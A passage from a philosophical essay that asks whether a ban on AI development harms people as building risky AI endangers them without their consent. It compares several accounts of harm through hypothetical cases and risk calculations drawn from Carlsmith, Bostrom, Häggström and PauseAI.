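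The counterfactual account is the obvious choice for someone who wants to defend the symmetry claim. It is the only one of the three that covers Ben, and the only one that makes stopping AI a harm without assuming that a state ban is one cause of the disease's later effects. The other two need that assumption. It is reasonable, but even with it they cover only people whose condition is bad or getting worse.

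However, the counterfactual account can also excuse people who build AI. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. He uses the example to argue that each country may have good reason to go slowly if the other does. But if the rival will rush anyway, your country lowers the risk by 10 percentage points by building it first. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, its decision does people no harm in expectation, even though the race has raised the risk from 10 per cent to 50.

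Immerman and Feit suggest asking what several agents do to people together, which would solve this problem. But an opponent of a ban can't apply the plain counterfactual account to the ban and switch to the joint version only when it helps his case. If two countries ban AI and either ban alone would have been enough to withhold its benefits, the plain account also implies that neither country harms people by withholding them.

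### One person can't lose both ways

Even if we accept the counterfactual account, there is a limit to the symmetry. Let B be a person's well-being if companies build AI and S her well-being if a state stops them. With only these two options,

harm of building = S − B, when this is positive

harm of stopping = B − S, when this is positive.

The two differences are the same size with opposite signs, so at most one of them is positive. If either building AI or stopping it harms Ana overall, the other would have benefited her by the same amount.

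The formulas with a stated default have the same limit. If the default action in Richens and colleagues' formula is either stopping or building AI, choosing that action can't count as harming anyone. Beckers and colleagues count an act as harmful only if an alternative would have left the person better off, which can't be true of both options.

The limit applies only to overall harm. If AI would cure Ana's disease but eliminate her job, building it and stopping it would each harm her in a different respect.

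It also doesn't apply to the historical account, which measures both acts from Ana's starting level of 50. She falls by 50 points if a failed launch kills her and we count death as 0, and by 30 if the ban helps bring her down to 20, so both acts can harm her. The same is true on a noncomparative account if being at 20 is bad in itself and the ban helps cause it.

So the counterfactual account can't support the claim that, whatever the result of a launch, both acts would harm *the same person*. This version of the symmetry claim needs one of the other accounts, together with the premise about causes. Over one year, it covers people like Ana but not people like Ben. Over forty years, it might cover nearly everyone, because nearly everyone's health gets worse with age.

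On the counterfactual account, both acts can still be harmful if they affect different people. Suppose the AI works as intended and cures Ana, but destroys the trade of a man called Emil, who ends the year at 45 points instead of 75. Stopping the AI would harm Ana by 50 points, and building it would harm Emil by 30.

Both acts can also harm the same person in different outcomes. Suppose a launch has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone.

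| | AI stopped | Launch succeeds | Launch fails | Expected harm of stopping | Expected harm of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 70 | 0 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Ben | 80 | 95 | 0 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 | 0.2 × 80 = 16 |

Before the launch, both acts carry some expected harm for both people. But Ana can expect to be 36 points better off with the launch than without it, while Ben can expect to be 4 points worse off. So the two options aren't equally bad for Ana, or for Ben, even though each might harm either of them, as building a motorway might.

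Building AI at once and stopping it for good can both be worse for someone than developing it more slowly. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date illustrates this. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| | Expected remaining years for the average person |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 700 |
| Launch after 9.4 years | About 910 |

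In the model, the average person loses about 210 years if AI is launched now instead of in 9.4 years, and about 870 if it is never launched. But never launching is the best option if the risk is 50 per cent, safety never improves, and people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before.

On the plain counterfactual account, the losses in the table are harms only if the careful launch would otherwise have happened. On this account, supporters of a ban don't deprive people of the 910 years if the real alternative is an immediate launch, and neither does a company that launches immediately if the only real alternative was a permanent ban.

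Many people who want to stop AI are also proposing a kind of delay. The campaign group PauseAI wants an indefinite pause, and says in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that development should resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI. Carlsmith criticises standards as high as formal proof because they ignore the losses from each further year of delay. If nobody ever finds such a proof, patients lose as much as they would under a permanent ban.

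### Costs instead of harms

Someone who wants to avoid these disputes can just say that stopping AI has downsides. Bostrom mostly writes this way. He says that waiting means continuing deaths and missed benefits, and Carlsmith says that even ideal restraint "isn't costless". This claim doesn't require an account of harm, because Ana will be 50 points lower without the technology whether or not we call her loss a harm.

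The symmetry claim is a good reply to anyone who thinks that stopping AI has no downside, but not all organised supporters of a pause think that. PauseAI says that the world might miss out on the benefits of AI if it paused too early, and that a permanent taboo on AI could leave people exposed to other dangers that AI would have helped avoid.

The weaker claim no longer rebuts the argument about consent, though. People often disadvantage others without their permission. A council that decides not to build a bridge leaves thousands of commuters with a longer drive, and a baker who retires leaves his customers with worse bread. Nobody thinks the council needed every commuter's permission, or that the baker needed his customers'. A supporter of a pause can therefore agree that it has disadvantages, even very large ones, and still object that AI companies are risking people's lives without asking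 them.

An opponent could reply that we should count the risk of being killed as a loss too, and compare the totals. A utilitarian can do this consistently, but he could then no longer appeal to consent on either side of the argument, and he would have to say that the taxi driver's main mistake was to overvalue five minutes. Anyone who thinks the driver also needed his passengers' permission will want to know why Altman doesn't need permission too.

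### Who stops, and how

Whether stopping AI needs other people's consent depends partly on who stops it. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several developers accept through an agreement or a law. A company acting alone can "burn a lead", using its head start over competitors for safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Either way, it stops only its own unfinished work.

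On the counterfactual account, such a pause may still harm Ana. But if that entitled her to forbid it, a researcher would also need every future patient's permission to change jobs. OpenAI's pause in September was one company's decision about its own models, so the complaint about consent is weak, even if the pause delays a cure. The delay may also be short. If a company with a six-month lead pauses and its competitors carry on, they can supply whatever it would have supplied, about six months late.

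An agreement between all the leading companies to stop could make a much bigger difference to Ana. If they would otherwise have cured her within a year, and they all stop for that year, together they leave her 50 points worse off. But as long as each company stops because the others have persuaded it, or have promised to stop too, nobody is preventing a willing company from helping her. That would change if one of them wanted to start again and the others went to court to prevent it.

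A state ban is the best case for the symmetry claim, because it blocks companies that want to continue. Enforcing a ban can also do harm of a more ordinary kind. PauseAI wants an international treaty and says that economic sanctions may be sufficient to enforce it, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. A missile strike on a data centre would harm the people inside on every account, whether or not blocking cures counts as harm. But they would have the same complaint if the data centre were used for weather forecasting, so this is an objection to the strike and not to stopping AI as such.

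An elected parliament that bans AI has something like the collective consent Häggström asks for from its voters, which a company that builds AI lacks. But patients abroad who would have received the cure had no vote on the ban, just as people abroad whom a launch might kill had no say in the company's decision. In this respect, the two acts are more alike than supporters of a ban may want to admit.

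### Cures and everything else

Barnett expects AI to bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. On the counterfactual account, people who miss out on any of these are harmed. This implies, implausibly, that a ban would impose on someone who wanted a better toothpaste in the same way that a catastrophe would impose on someone it killed, differing only in amount. The account makes it easy to say that stopping AI harms people, but only by using "harm" so broadly that causing much of it plainly requires nobody's consent.

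The historical and noncomparative accounts classify fewer cases as harm, excluding both the toothpaste and Ben's 15 points. But combined with the premise about causes, the noncomparative account might support a complaint from a family that stays in severe poverty.

It is less clear what these accounts imply about very long lives. Bostrom's main example is a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Shiffrin counts natural deaths as harms, so on her view a death at 90 that AI could have prevented is still a harm. Someone who judges people's condition by what is normal for humans might say that dying at 90 is normal and that the next thirteen centuries would be a pure benefit. On that view, most of the years in Bostrom's calculation would be a reason to want AI but would give people no complaint against a ban.

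If AI's benefits to Ben are pure benefits, risking his life for them is also harder to justify. Shiffrin's case of the falling gold suggests that a gift can't make up for injuring someone who didn't agree to the risk. Ben, unlike an unconscious patient, can also say whether he accepts the risk.

A ban could be written to spare as many cures as possible. PauseAI would restrict the largest general models and leave alone narrow systems such as those used in medical diagnosis. If this worked, most of what people lost would be closer to Ben's 15 points than to Ana's 50. Carlsmith thinks narrower AI might provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, but guesses that relying on it would mean giving up more than its advocates hope.

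### Ana's permission and Ben's

Ana can make a strong case that she and Ben are in the same position. Ben wants nobody to launch AI without his permission. If he gets his way, she may die of a disease that other people were willing and able to cure, without anyone having asked her. Ben would be deciding for her as well as himself, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, who decides only about his own body. Ana can't accept the risk for herself alone, because any launch would expose Ben to it too.

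Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery doesn't help here. As one reader objected, it ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner choose when to operate. A surgeon can treat the patients who agree and send the others home, but a decision about AI applies to everyone, including both those who would accept the risk and those who would refuse it.

So Ana is right that Ben can't have an unconditional veto. He can reply that he doesn't need one, because he is asking other people not to put him in danger, while she is asking them not to interfere with those who are about to help her. Her demand has a limit. Foot's case of the hospital gas suggests that patients can't insist that everyone stand aside while their rescuers kill somebody else.

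If that is right, Ana has to show that the launch is permissible before she can say that the ban wronged her. But the consent argument was about whether anyone may launch AI without Ben's consent. She can't use the symmetry claim to settle this, because the claim works only if the launch is permissible. Showing that the ban harmed her, on any of the accounts, wouldn't solve this problem.

Her best response is that the risk is too small to need Ben's consent. People accept slight risks from strangers' cars every day, and Häggström agrees that some level of AI risk is too small to object to. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits, while Barnett thinks it is very low.

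If the risk were one in a million, a launch would kill 8,000 people on average (8 billion × 0.000001). Häggström considers that a great many deaths for one product, though he won't say that the calculation alone makes the launch wrong. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by one day would lead to more deaths than the launch would on average. Ana's complaint would then be very strong. At a risk of 20 per cent, the launch would kill 1.6 billion people on average, which is hard to compare with the risks from traffic.

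Ben could also reasonably accept the first launch but refuse the tenth, because the risk accumulates. If each new system carried Aaronson's 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Häggström makes this point to argue against accepting the same risk again for every new model.

Ben might add that stopping AI leaves the choice open. If people later decide they were too cautious, they can build it then, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason for humanity to prefer a delay when it can't tell how large the risk is. It won't console Ana, who may die before people decide to build it.
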